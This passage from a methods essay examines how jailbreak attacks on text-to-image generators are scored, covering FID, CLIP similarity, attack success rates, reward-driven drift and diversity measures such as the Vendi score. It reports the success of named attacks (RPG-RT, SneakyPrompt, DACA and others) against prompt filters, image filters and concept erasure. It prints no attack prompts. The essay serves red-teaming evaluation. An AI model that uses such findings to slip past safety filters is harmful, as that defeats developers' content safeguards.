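Other results in the paper support this. The share of returned images that were violations was similar with both filters. For RAB, it works out to about 100% with the prompt filter and 95% with the image filter, using the vision-language model's labels, though the first figure is very rough because the paper rounds the rates to whole percentages. RAB's FID was between 143 and 169 against the six safety measures that act inside the generator, which can change every picture but block nothing. A filter that doesn't alter the pictures would be unlikely to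 make them less faithful than measures designed to change them.

The cause is unclear because the paper gives no image counts and doesn't say whether the reference images for blocked prompts stayed in the comparison. If they did, the scenes missing from the generated images would raise FID, as they probably did for Ring-A-Bell in Cao and colleagues' results. The prompts that pass may also be unusual, since a text classifier tends to let through those whose wording has moved furthest from the forbidden subject, and their images may have moved away from it too. The number of images can't be the whole explanation, since MMA had an FID of 151 at a 35% bypass rate with a keyword filter, while DACA had an FID of 197 at 33% with the text classifier.

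To separate these explanations, the tester could take RAB's images from the run with the image filter and recalculate FID many times, each time using five prompts per category chosen at random. If the scores were around 300, the small number of prompts would be enough to explain the result. If they were much lower, the particular prompts that passed the text classifier must matter, which the tester could check by recalculating FID for those prompts.

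Until someone does this, the prompt-filter column is poor evidence of which attack best preserves meaning. MMA has the second-worst FID in that column but the best FID of all seven attacks against the image filter, where nearly every prompt produced an image.

### High CLIP similarity without a violation

CLIP similarity is an ordinary average, so the number of images doesn't bias it. But a small sample makes the estimate less certain, and the average still covers only the attempts that produced an image.

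This may explain why P4D-N had a high CLIP similarity but an ASR of 0% in Cao and colleagues' results for politicians. Each attack had 900 attempts, 30 for each of 30 requests. GuardT2I is a prompt filter, while SLD-strong uses guidance and never blocks a request.

| Attack and safety measure | ASR | CLIP similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4D-N, GuardT2I | 0% | 0.8325 | 197.61 |
| RPG-RT, GuardT2I | 41% | 0.7560 | 140.75 |
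| P4D-N, SLD-strong | 0% | 0.4952 | 160.06 |
| RPG-RT, SLD-strong | 10.56% | 0.5886 | 134.45 |

With GuardT2I, P4D-N has a higher CLIP similarity than RPG-RT but a much worse (higher) FID. We would expect this if only a few prompts got through and the resulting images closely matched those prompts. The images could be ordinary scenes without the politician.

With SLD-strong, every attempt produces an image, so P4D-N's CLIP similarity of 0.4952, about the level of unrelated pictures, is an average over all the attempts. The 0.8325 in the other row may be an average over only a handful. The two rows aren't a controlled comparison, because P4D-N builds different prompts for each system and SLD-strong changes the pictures.

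Cao and colleagues give a blocked attempt a similarity of 0 when they define the goal of their own attack. If they had used that rule for the reported scores, P4D-N would not have benefited from blocked prompts. RPG-RT's score on GuardT2I would be at least 0.31, since at least 41% of its attempts produced an image. The paper doesn't report a bypass rate for P4D-N, so its score could be anywhere from 0.001, if one image got through, to 0.83, if nearly all did.

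However, if blocked attempts score 0, a low average could mean either that the filter blocked many attempts or that the returned images were unfaithful. Reporting the bypass rate alongside an average over only the returned images distinguishes the two.

### Scoring only the successes

Some studies also leave out images that the detector labelled harmless. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* calculates its text-to-image CLIP score only on successful attacks, and warns that this favours competing methods because they were scored on "smaller, easier subsets" of the requests.

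An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Two attacks try the same ten bicycle requests. Attack C succeeds on two easy ones, with a similarity of 0.85. Attack D succeeds on the same two with 0.88, and on six harder ones with 0.70. Attack C's average is 0.85 and Attack D's is 0.745, even though Attack D did at least as well on every request.

The subsets in the paper differed greatly in size. The paper tested 95 requests for sexual content on 16 systems, so each attack had 1,520 chances to succeed. The reported ASRs imply 114 successes for DACA and 1,095 for the better version of the paper's own attack. DACA had the higher CLIP score, 0.329 against 0.300. This could be because DACA succeeded on easier requests or because its images were more faithful, and the paper doesn't compare the two attacks on the requests where both succeeded.

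The warning is only partly right for FID, because easier requests may lower a rival attack's FID but fewer images tend to raise it, and we can't tell which effect is larger. DACA's FID was 219, compared with 110 for the paper's attack. The paper also defines FID inconsistently, as a score for successful images in the main text and for all generated images in the supplement.

The same paper avoids this problem in a separate test. It counts an attempt as successful only if the detector flags the image and the CLIP score is at least 0.26, and it divides by all 95 requests, so failing on hard requests can't raise an attack's score. Under this rule, the ASR of the paper's own attack against one prompt filter fell from 80% to 74.74%, because five of its 76 successes had CLIP scores below 0.26. The paper gives these stricter figures only for its own attack, so they can't be used to rank it against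 the others.

### Making the comparison fair

The most useful step is to score every attack on the same requests. A tester can compare FID and CLIP similarity on the requests for which every attack produced an image, and separately report how many requests each attack succeeded on. If one attack succeeded on only two requests, the comparison will be weak evidence about faithfulness, but the reported count will make that clear.

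If the generator is open, it is better to switch the filter off and produce images for all the altered prompts, including the blocked ones. This works because a filter doesn't change how the generator makes images. FID and CLIP similarity then measure how well the rewording preserves the request, and the bypass rate measures how often it gets past the filter. This doesn't work for concept erasure or guidance, where the safety measure is part of how the image is made, or for commercial products whose filters the tester can't remove.

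FID comparisons also need equal sample sizes. If one attack has 2,000 images and another has 300, the tester can draw 300 at random from the larger set, calculate FID, and repeat this many times to get an average. Some unfairness remains because, as Chong and Forsyth found, *K* differs between generators. *M3-Score* found that with 100 images, FID varied by 3.6% from one random sample to the next, while the paper's own unbiased measure varied by 6.7%. It concludes that FID is suitable for comparisons within a study at one small sample size, but not for comparisons with other studies. Low variation doesn't mean that the score is accurate, since the FID of every sample can be too high by a similar amount.

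The tester should also measure the lowest FID an attack could reasonably achieve. To do this, the tester runs the original requests through the undefended model a second time, takes as many images as the attack produced, and calculates their FID against the reference images. If this baseline is 50, an attack that scores 55 produces images nearly as close to the references as the undefended model's own.

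More reference images would also help, and they are easy to generate when the undefended model is open. With 95 requests, generating 22 images per request instead of five would give 2,090 images, just enough that the covariance matrix could have full rank.

Mathematical corrections are less useful in red-teaming because they need too many images. Chong and Forsyth calculate FID at 15 sample sizes of at least 5,000 images each, fit a straight line against 1/*N*, and read off the value where 1/*N* is 0. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) estimates the error from a single set of images and subtracts it, but this requires more images than features, which means more than 2,048 for Inception. Bińkowski and colleagues proved that no formula can remove the error for every distribution. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) notes that reducing the error often means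 generating many more images, which becomes very expensive when developers repeat the evaluation.

KID and CMMD avoid this error, so they are better choices when the numbers of images are small or unequal. But they don't correct for missing requests. Thirty pictures of one canal bridge will differ from pictures of 95 places whichever distance the tester uses.

Each score should therefore come with the number of attempts, the number of images used to calculate it and the number of requests that produced them. For the bicycle test, a clear entry might be "3,000 attempts on 100 requests; 240 images returned, from 8 requests; CLIP similarity 0.74 on those 240 images; FID not calculated".

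## Attack success that rises as images drift from the request

Equal sample sizes remove one source of misleading scores, but ASR can also rise because the images match the original requests less closely. This is most likely when an automated red-teamer learns only from the detector's labels.

### Why optimisation favours the easiest violation

Suppose an automated red-teamer earns one point for each image the detector flags and nothing otherwise. In the bicycle test, it has two kinds of prompt. Faithful prompts keep the postman and the bakery, and 5% of them succeed. Wall prompts always aim for the red bicycle against the white wall, and 60% of them succeed. If each round of training makes a kind of prompt more common in proportion to its success rate, the ratio of wall prompts to faithful ones grows twelvefold every round. Starting from one wall prompt in a hundred, the ratio after *n*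 rounds is

$$\frac{1}{99}\times\left(\frac{0.60}{0.05}\right)^n$$

| Rounds of training | Share of wall prompts | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5.6% |
| 1 | 11% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 59% | 37.6% |
| 3 | 95% | 57.0% |

The attack success rate rises tenfold, although neither kind of prompt has become more effective. If the detector wrongly flags some harmless images, the red-teamer can also drift towards those, as RPG-RT probably did with NudeNet.

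Developers have the same problem when they train an image generator to maximise an automatic score. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines this "reward hacking" as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse. In one *Pref-GRPO* (2025) experiment, images became badly oversaturated at around training step 160 while the score from HPSv2, a model that predicts human preferences, kept rising. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that generators trained on many different scores tended to produce images with visible artifacts, and that combining several scores only partly helped.

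*Pref-GRPO* attributes the collapse partly to how the training method rescales scores. The method compares images in small groups and measures each score relative to the group's average and spread. When all the images in a group score about the same, this amplifies differences that mean very little. Two images that score 0.70 and 0.71 can produce as strong a training signal as two that score 0.20 and 0.90.

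These experiments changed the generator itself. A red-teamer that changes only the prompts can't make the generator draw anything it couldn't draw before, so the images seem more likely to drift to an easier scene than to collapse in quality.

*GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared automated red-teamers with different rewards on Stable Diffusion 2.1. One was rewarded only for how harmful a group of detectors rated its images, while another was also rewarded for varied prompts. The researchers measured image diversity by comparing each red-teamer's images with one another, with higher values for more varied images.

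| Category | Reward | Average harm score | Image diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Harm only | 0.842 | 0.338 |
| Nudity | Harm and varied prompts | 0.757 | 0.418 |
| Violence | Harm only | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Violence | Harm and varied prompts | 0.880 | 0.457 |
| Hate | Harm only | 0.145 | 0.658 |
| Hate | Harm and varied prompts | 0.583 | 0.501 |

For nudity and violence, the harm-only red-teamer had the highest harm scores and the least varied images of all the methods tested. For hate, it converged on nearly identical prompts that mostly produced harmless images.

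The harm-only reward also did not account for the safety filters. Only 0.7% of the nudity prompts and none of the violence prompts from the red-teamer trained with it produced a violation that got past the filters. The rate was 18.7% for its hate prompts, which had by far the lowest harm score. The red-teamer with the variety reward had a much higher harm score for hate, but only 2.9% of its hate prompts produced a violation that got past the filters. A high detector score during training therefore does not guarantee a high ASR.

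### Two experiments with RPG-RT

Cao and colleagues tested what happens when an attack has less reason to preserve the requested scene. When two images for the same request have the same outcome, such as two violations, RPG-RT prefers the one with the higher score:

$$\text{score}=\text{harm score}+c\times\text{scene similarity}$$

Both parts come from the model that splits a CLIP embedding into harmfulness and the rest of the scene. The weight *c* on scene similarity is normally 2. In an invented example, the bicycle against the wall has a harm score of 0.95 and a scene similarity of 0.50, while a postman with a half-hidden bicycle has 0.60 and 0.80. The wall image scores higher with *c* = 1 (1.45 to 1.40), but the postman image scores higher with *c* = 2 (2.20 to 1.95).

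The target system in both experiments was Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its built-in filter, and the requests were for nudity. In the first experiment, Cao and colleagues removed each of the scoring model's four loss terms in turn:

| Loss term removed | ASR | CLIP similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16% | 0.6998 | 76.18 |
| Harm | 25.16% | 0.7293 | 69.54 |
| Innocuous content | 60.00% | 0.6476 | 100.21 |
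| Similarity | 34.67% | 0.7219 | 67.69 |
| Reconstruction | 30.53% | 0.7381 | 69.23 |

Removing the innocuous-content term, which keeps harmfulness out of the scene part, added 480 violations over 2,850 attempts but made both CLIP similarity and FID worse. This is likely because most of the reference images are presumably violations, so without the term an image could get a high "scene similarity" partly for being harmful, whatever its setting.

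The second experiment varied the weight on scene similarity:

| Weight *c* | ASR | CLIP similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 77.72% | 0.6565 | 107.67 |
| 1.5 | 47.26% | 0.6831 | 77.35 |
| 2.0 | 43.16% | 0.6998 | 76.18 |
| 2.5 | 31.86% | 0.7269 | 65.39 |
| 3.0 | 23.05% | 0.7392 | 68.42 |

ASR falls and CLIP similarity rises at every step. The same attack on the same system can therefore have an ASR of 23% or 78%, depending on how much weight its designers give to preserving the scene. An ASR reported without that weight, or without some measure of similarity, is hard to interpret.

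The filter probably causes some of this trade-off. It checks the finished image against a list of unsafe concepts, and the reference images are the kind it is meant to block. An attack that reproduced them perfectly would often fail, so some drift may be necessary to get past the filter.

FID and CLIP similarity mostly agree. Between weights of 2.5 and 3.0, however, similarity improves while FID gets slightly worse. In the first experiment, removing the reconstruction term gives the best similarity, but removing the similarity term gives the best FID. These differences are small, and Cao and colleagues report one result per setting with no margin of error. The filter may also have let through different numbers of images, which would affect FID.

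The discrepancy between FID and similarity is larger at the lowest weight, 1.0. Similarity rises by 0.027 both from 1.0 to 1.5 and from 2.0 to 2.5, but FID falls by 30 over the first step and only 11 over the second. As a set, the images at 1.0 differ from the reference images more than their individual similarities would suggest. A shortage of images can't explain the high FID there, because an ASR of 77.72% means that at least 2,215 images got through.

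### Are the extra successes low-quality and homogeneous?

Cao and colleagues inferred from the poor FID and CLIP similarity that the images might be low-quality and repetitive, but they didn't measure quality or repetition directly. Both scores cover every returned image, so they don't describe the extra successes specifically.

Similarity could have fallen from 0.6998 to 0.6476 because every image moved slightly away from its request, or because about a quarter of the images became completely unrelated to theirs, with a similarity of about 0.5, while the rest stayed the same.

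Some indirect evidence suggests that the images were too alike. On the same system, RPG-RT without the innocuous-content term had a much higher CLIP similarity than Ring-A-Bell (0.6476 against 0.5884) but a worse FID (100.21 against 85.67). Its images were individually closer to their reference images but further from them as a set, which could happen if they shared a pose, background or style that the reference images lacked.

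The ordinary version of RPG-RT shows the same pattern on Stable Diffusion 3, where no filter removes images, so different numbers of images can't fully explain it. RPG-RT had a CLIP similarity of 0.6939 and an FID of 87.78, compared with 0.5995 and 72.54 for Ring-A-Bell. But a shared style is enough to produce this pattern, so it doesn't show that the images were near copies.

The altered prompts also became more predictable, with perplexity falling from 18.81 to 12.25 without the innocuous-content term and to 8.36 when that term had a weight of 1.0. Stock phrases would lower perplexity, but so would fluent writing.

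The evidence for low quality is much weaker. Every version of the experiment used the same generator, and FID is a poor guide to perceived image quality. The extra violations could be clear, varied pictures of people in settings that nobody requested. They would then be real failures of the filter, and part of the rise in ASR would be a real gain for the red-teamer. Asking people about the quality, scene and repetition in a random sample of violations from each version would settle the question.

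### An earlier attack that aimed to break images

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, had already reported that FID rose with attack success. However, they altered ordinary prompts to make the requested object disappear or blend into something else, rather than to produce forbidden content. An attack succeeded when a classifier no longer recognised the object, so a street scene missing the requested bicycle would count as a success.

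They used 1,000 kinds of object and animal, generated 50 images for each, and calculated FID against real photographs:

| Prompts | Success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Short, unchanged | – | 18.51 |
| Short, random changes | 79.2% | 29.21 |
| Short, optimised changes | 91.1% | 30.09 |
| Long, unchanged | – | 17.95 |
| Long, random changes | 41.4% | 24.16 |
| Long, optimised changes | 81.2% | 29.65 |

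The test almost guarantees that FID will rise. If the zebra pictures have no zebras in them, the full set will look less like a set of photographs that includes zebras. This attack was designed to cause drift, so the result is weak evidence that attacks seeking forbidden content must drift too.

FID didn't always rise with attack success. When Du and colleagues varied the length of the search for long prompts, the most successful setting also had the lowest, and therefore best, FID. The success rate was 68.7% with an FID of 34.00 at 50 steps, 81.2% with 29.65 at 100 steps, and 67.2% with 45.23 at 150 steps.

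They also tested removing two constraints on the wording. Removing both raised success from 81.2% to 91.3% and FID from 29.65 to 39.14, much as in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Nearly all of the increase came from removing the constraint that kept the prompts fluent. With only the constraint on meaning in place, success was 89.8% and FID was 39.93, so keeping the text similar did little to prevent the images from changing.

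### The trade-off in newer attacks

Chen and colleagues describe a "sharp trade-off" between getting past filters and preserving the request. Their best evidence comes from adding parts to their own attack one at a time. They measured bypass rates rather than ASR:

| Version of the attack | Text filter bypass | Image filter bypass | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 29.5% | 58.0% | 0.2579 |
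| Repeated attempts without feedback | 47.0% | 62.5% | 0.2457 |
| With feedback from the text filter | 91.5% | 66.5% | 0.2557 |
| With CLIP feedback as well | 88.0% | 56.5% | 0.2760 |
| With a further component | 99.0% | 59.0% | 0.2762 |

Repeated attempts without feedback got past the filters more often but lowered the CLIP score, so keeping whichever attempts pass may be enough to cause some drift. Adding CLIP feedback raised the score but lowered both bypass rates. Adding another component raised the text bypass rate to its highest level without lowering the CLIP score, so the trade-off between text bypass and CLIP score isn't fixed.

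Image bypass recovered only slightly, to 59.0%, still below the 66.5% from before the CLIP feedback. We would expect this if the trade-off is harder to avoid with image filters. A reworded prompt can look harmless and still produce the requested picture, but an image filter examines the picture itself.

The trade-off is less clear when Chen and colleagues compare different attacks. Against one text filter, DACA had a bypass rate of 79.2% and a CLIP score of 0.2283, while PGJ had 20.5% and 0.2792. But MMA-Diffusion did badly on both measures, with 26.0% and 0.2285, and JailFuzzer did fairly well on both, with 73.5% and 0.2701. DACA is the clearest example of the trade-off, but its results may come from only 24 prompts. Chen and colleagues had that many DACA prompts in a separate analysis, and 19 successes out of 24 would give 79.2%.

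Cao and colleagues' comparisons between attacks don't show a consistent trade-off either. One attack can be better than another on both measures: against a keyword filter, RPG-RT had the highest ASR of the seven attacks, 80.98%, and the best FID, 52.25. The trade-off is easier to see when researchers change one setting of a single attack.

When two attacks succeed on different requests, comparing their average CLIP scores can also suggest a false trade-off between attack success and similarity to the request. In *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models*, the paper's own attack had a higher average ASR than MMA-Diffusion, about 72% against 47%, but a lower CLIP score, about 0.30 against 0.33. On the cases where both succeeded, the paper's attack had the higher CLIP score, 0.3159 against 0.3045. The paper doesn't identify the target systems covered by this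 second comparison.

The same paper's stricter ASR, which also requires a CLIP score of at least 0.26, gives some idea of how common off-target violations are. These are the results for one version of its attack on 95 requests for sexual content:

| Target system | Usual ASR | Stricter ASR | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 97.89% | 95.79% | 2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with built-in filter | 86.32% | 77.89% | 10% |
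| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.52% | 57.89% | 18% |
| SLD (inference-time guidance) | 51.58% | 38.95% | 24% |

Here the off-target share is largest where ASR is lowest, the opposite of the pattern in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Both patterns can hold, because on a single system an attack succeeds more often when it gives less weight to preserving the scene, while across systems stronger safety measures may push the same attack's images further from the request. Guidance also changes the images directly. A high ASR alone is therefore not a sign of drift.

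The shares are approximate. For Stable Diffusion XL, the average CLIP score fell from 0.3174 to 0.3139 under the stricter rule. Discarding only the lowest scores can't lower an average, so the two averages may come from separate runs of the attack, or one may be an error. People may also accept an image as a match even if it scores just below 0.26.

### When an off-target violation counts

Researchers disagree about whether to count off-target violations as successes. In *JANUS*, Zheng and colleagues argue that getting past a filter matters only if the image still matches the original prompt. Ying and colleagues require the text in an image to be both harmful and relevant to the request. *Dynamic Defense Profiling* calls an off-target violation a "semantic failure" but counts it toward the main ASR. Wang and colleagues count any sufficiently harmful image that gets past the filters as a success.

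If a developer forbids bicycles everywhere, any image containing one is a violation. The original request also hardly matters to a developer who wants to improve an image filter, because the filter must recognise forbidden content in whatever picture it receives. Wang and colleagues argue that varied violations are more useful for this because they provide a broader range of training examples. An off-target violation that looks unlike the others could be more valuable than another that matches the request.

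An unsafe image that doesn't match the prompt can be more serious than one that does. If someone asks for a harmless picture and gets a sexual image, the mismatch is part of the harm. *ART* looked for this kind of failure, and requiring images to match their prompts could have excluded some of the worst cases.

Whether the image matches the request matters much more when the harm depends on the scene. Cao and colleagues' detector for politicians flags any image in which a target politician seems to appear. A picture of a politician standing in a garden therefore raises ASR, even if the developer forbids only deceptive pictures. Their detector for discrimination flags faces with darker skin, which is not discriminatory in itself. In both cases, an off-target image may be an ordinary picture that the detector wrongly counts as a successful attack.

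The stricter ASR is the better estimate when the developer is worried about users getting one particular picture, such as a faked photograph, and the usual ASR is better when a rule forbids the content everywhere. Reporting both lets readers choose, and the difference between them estimates how many violations did not match the request.

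## Repeated images and the number of distinct failures

An attack can stay close to the requested scene and still have an inflated ASR, because every violation counts toward ASR even if it repeats an earlier one. If a red-teamer finds one prompt that reliably makes the bicycle-free generator produce a red bicycle, and runs it until there are 100 violations, the developer has learned about only one weakness.

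Repetition also leaves other weaknesses undiscovered. Suppose the generator has ten weaknesses and a search collects 100 violations. If each violation is equally likely to come from any of the ten, the search will almost certainly find them all. If 99% of violations come from one weakness and the other nine share the remaining 1%, the search will find about two on average, even though it reports the same number of violations.

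*DREAM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why automated searches repeat themselves. Many of them start each seed prompt without using what they learned from the last one, so they can produce the same results again, especially if the seeds are alike. *FLIRT* (2023) does use its earlier results, as feedback for a language model that writes the next prompt. But this can also cause repetition, because a model that imitates past successes will tend to write similar prompts.

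### Why the usual measures can miss repetition

An attack that produces the same street scene for 20 requests can have the same average CLIP similarity as one that produces 20 different images. Comparing each attack's images with one another would distinguish the two, since the similarity would be 1 for the first attack and perhaps 0.65 for the second.

FID is sensitive to a loss of variety, but how sensitive it is depends on the reference images. Identical pictures have no spread, so the spread term in the formula equals the total variance of the reference images. If the means match, FID equals that variance. Repetition therefore adds less to FID in a narrow category, where all the requests describe similar scenes.

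### Average pairwise similarity

The simplest direct measure is the average similarity between every pair of the attack's images. With *n* images and embeddings $v_1$ to $v_n$, it is

$$\text{pairwise similarity}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

Identical images have a pairwise similarity of 1. Calculating pairwise similarity requires no reference images, so it also works for tests that have no original requests. With CLIP embeddings, even unrelated images may score about 0.5, so a tester should compare the result with the pairwise similarity of the same number of reference images.

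Average pairwise similarity can be low even when a set contains many copies. Suppose an attack produces 100 images, made up of ten copies of each of ten unrelated pictures, and that similarity is 1 for copies and 0 otherwise. Of the 4,950 pairs, 450 are copies, so the average is about 0.09. A set of 100 different pictures in which every pair has a similarity of 0.09 would have the same average.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, found a real case of this among models that generate molecules. A score based on average similarity ranked one model among the most diverse, although its output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. Their own measure, the Vendi score, ranked it the least diverse.

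### The Vendi score

The Vendi score estimates how many completely different images a set is worth. The tester first puts the similarity of every pair of images into an *n*-by-*n* table *K*, with 1 on the diagonal, and divides the table by *n*. The next step is to find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_n$ of the result. These are never negative and add up to 1, and each is roughly the share of the set that belongs to one independent kind of picture. Then:

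$$\text{Vendi score}=\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

If all the images are identical, every entry in *K* is 1. One eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the sum is 0 and the score is exp(0) = 1. (The formula treats 0 log 0 as 0.)

If the images are completely different, *K* has 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. Each eigenvalue is then 1/*n*, so the expression in brackets is log *n* and the score is *n*.

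The ten pictures repeated ten times have ten eigenvalues of 0.1, so their Vendi score is 10. The 100 different pictures have the same average similarity but a Vendi score of about 87.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family with an adjustable order *q*:

$$\text{Vendi score}_q=\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The original score is the case where the order *q* approaches 1. Low orders give more weight to rare pictures. At infinite order, the score is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue and is most sensitive to duplicates. The paper recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and the infinite order for detecting duplication.

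The two invented attacks with an ASR of 40% show the difference. Attack B's 40 violations were 38 copies of the red bicycle and two other pictures. Attack A's 40 violations included 31 different pictures. For the table, nine of these are assumed to appear twice. Similarity is again 1 between copies of the same picture and 0 between different pictures.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
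| Different pictures | 31 | 3 |
| Average pairwise similarity | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Vendi score, order 0.1 | 30.8 | 2.6 |
| Vendi score, original | 29.3 | 1.3 |
| Vendi score, infinite order | 20.0 | 1.1 |

In practice, similarities are rarely 0, which lowers the scores. If unrelated images have a CLIP similarity of 0.5, 40 unrelated images get a Vendi score of about 12, even though all 40 are different. Comparing the score with that of 40 reference images, using the same embeddings, is safer than reading it as a count of different pictures.

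Friedman and Dieng also warn that random noise can get a high Vendi score, so garbled outputs may look varied. They recommend using the score with a measure of quality.

In a comparison of three generators of cat pictures, FID was 5.57, 7.25 and 10.69, while the Vendi scores were 13.09, 13.55 and 14.91. The generator with the best (lowest) FID had the least varied images, possibly because it produced many near copies. The differences in Vendi score are small, but they show that a better FID doesn't guarantee less repetition.

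### Precision and recall for generators

*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2019) measures the quality and variety of generated images separately, as precision and recall. Neither term refers here to how accurately a detector labels images. In red-teaming, precision would be the share of the attack's images that fall within the range of the reference images, and recall would be the share of reference images that fall within the range of the attack's images.

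To estimate the range of a set, the method draws a sphere around each image in feature space. The sphere reaches as far as that image's *k*th nearest neighbour in the same set. Let $f(x,S)$ be 1 if image *x* lies inside at least one sphere belonging to set *S*, and 0 otherwise. With attack images *A* and reference images *R*:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}f(a,R)\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}f(r,A)$$

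Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used *k* = 3, with features from the image-recognition network VGG-16 and 50,000 images per set in most experiments. They tested a face generator with a setting that limited variety. When that setting was strict, the faces were sharp but had similar poses, colours and backgrounds, and they scored high on precision and low on recall.

Two other versions of the generator had almost the same FID, although one made good faces with limited variety and the other made nearly all its faces badly. The second had much lower precision. In another test, a generator of everyday objects had very low recall for lemons and broccoli but a fairly good FID. The researchers explain that pictures of these objects vary little to begin with, so missing much of the variety hardly affects FID.

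Recall may also fail to distinguish an attack that repeats one picture from an attack that repeats several. If every picture appears at least four times, its third nearest neighbour is an exact copy, so its sphere has a radius of 0. Recall is then 0 whether the attack repeated one picture 100 times or 20 pictures five times each, unless a reference image has exactly the same features as one of those pictures.

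A few unusual images can cause the opposite error. In Attack B, each of the two other pictures has at least two red-bicycle copies among its three nearest neighbours, so its sphere reaches the red bicycle. These two large spheres could contain many reference images, so the attack could have high recall even though it produced only three different pictures.

*A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) describes coverage as a response to this sensitivity to outliers. Coverage uses spheres around the reference images instead, and measures the share that contain at least one attack image. With five reference images per request, as in Cao and colleagues' experiments, most spheres would probably span the pictures for one request, so coverage would roughly measure how many of the requested scenes the attack reproduced.

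Neither recall nor coverage reliably measures how often a picture repeats. Extra copies leave coverage unchanged, and recall can fall to 0 whether repetition is mild or severe. Of the three cat generators, the one with the lowest Vendi score had the highest recall. To measure repetition, a tester therefore also needs pairwise similarity or a Vendi score.

### Using two success rates to find clusters

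Readers can sometimes tell without seeing the images whether successes came from a few requests. Cao and colleagues report both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of requests with at least one success in 30 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the second rate would be about $1-(1-p)^{30}$. If the reported rate is much lower, some requests succeeded far more often than others.

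The table applies this to 95 requests for nudity. AdvUnlearn uses concept erasure and SLD-max uses inference-time guidance, so neither blocks requests. The numbers of violations and requests were calculated from the reported percentages.

| Attack and safety measure | ASR by image | Violations | Expected share of requests | Reported share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion, AdvUnlearn | 0.95% | 27 | 25% | 24.21% (23) |
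| SneakyPrompt, AdvUnlearn | 0.74% | 21 | 20% | 16.84% (16) |
| Ring-A-Bell, keyword filter | 0.74% | 21 | 20% | 1.05% (1) |
| SneakyPrompt, SLD-max | 12.53% | 357 | 98% | 73.68% (70) |

The two attacks with an ASR of 0.74% both produced 21 violations. SneakyPrompt's came from 16 requests, while Ring-A-Bell's all came from one.

SneakyPrompt's successes on SLD-max are also clearly clustered. If every request had the same chance of success, about 93 should have succeeded at least once, but only 70 did. Both rates would fit if, for example, about a quarter of the requests never succeed and the rest succeed about 17% of the time. The altered prompts must differ in how well they work against the guidance, because blocking can't explain the clustering.

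MMA-Diffusion's result on AdvUnlearn is consistent with every request having the same chance of success, but it doesn't rule out unequal chances. If half the requests could never succeed and the other half had twice the average chance, about 22% of requests would have at least one success. With equal chances, the expected figure is 25%, and 95 requests are too few to distinguish the two. Scattered false alarms from the NudeNet detector would also produce this pattern, so some of the 27 violations may not be real.

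The calculation detects only clustering by request. Thirty successes from one request could be 30 different pictures, while 30 requests with one success each could all have produced the same picture. When the two rates suggest clustering, a tester should look at the images to see whether they repeat.

### How red-teaming studies measure variety

Many red-teaming studies measure the variety of the prompts instead of the images. In its comparison of methods, *ART* marks diversity only as present or absent. It marks both itself and FLIRT as diverse, but later measurements show a large difference between them.

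Li and colleagues calculated the average pairwise cosine similarity of the prompts' text embeddings, with lower values meaning more variety. They also measured the share of prompts that produced a violation in at least one of three tries, according to a classifier. These are some of their results for sexual content on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Source of prompts | Prompts that succeeded | Prompt similarity |
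|---|---|---|
| I2P (written by people) | 51.5% | 0.49 |
| ART | 14.9% | 0.48 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 91.0% | 0.63 |
| FLIRT | 91.8% | 0.77 |
| DREAM | 92.2% | 0.50 |

FLIRT and DREAM had almost the same success rate, but FLIRT's prompts were much more alike. ART's prompts were as varied as human-written ones, but few of them worked. Success and variety therefore need separate measures, though DREAM did well on both.

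DREAM had an advantage on this measure because its training penalised similar prompts. Li and colleagues reduced this advantage by using a different embedding model for the evaluation. They also asked 30 volunteers to rate the variety of sets of prompts, but not of the images, from 1 to 5. DREAM's ratings were similar to those of prompts written by people.

Kharlapenko and colleagues examined how much an attack's prompts differed from its starting material. For RPG-RT, they took 33 seed prompts and about 150 rewordings of each. Prompts from the same seed had an average similarity of 0.81. For their own attack, RISE, the average was 0.54 within each of three seeds, and 0.64 when they also grouped the prompts by the strategy that produced them. RISE's prompts also contained three to four times as many different word pairs per attempt.

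When the researchers read RPG-RT's successful prompts, they found that most of them repeated or lightly recombined parts of the seeds. Replacing the seeds with simpler ones reduced the number of successes to zero, according to their calibrated detector. This suggests that RPG-RT's results on DALL·E 3 depended heavily on the quality of its seeds.

The similarity figures are less conclusive. RPG-RT is supposed to preserve the original request, so its prompts should stay fairly close to the seed. The figures also measure similarity only among prompts from the same seed. RPG-RT had 33 seeds and RISE had three, so RPG-RT's prompts could be more varied overall even though they are more alike within each seed.

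### Why varied prompts don't guarantee varied images

Very different prompts can lead to the same picture. A generator damaged by concept erasure might draw the same red bicycle against a white wall whether the prompt mentions a school yard, a canal bridge or a railway station. One prompt can also produce many different pictures from different starting noise.

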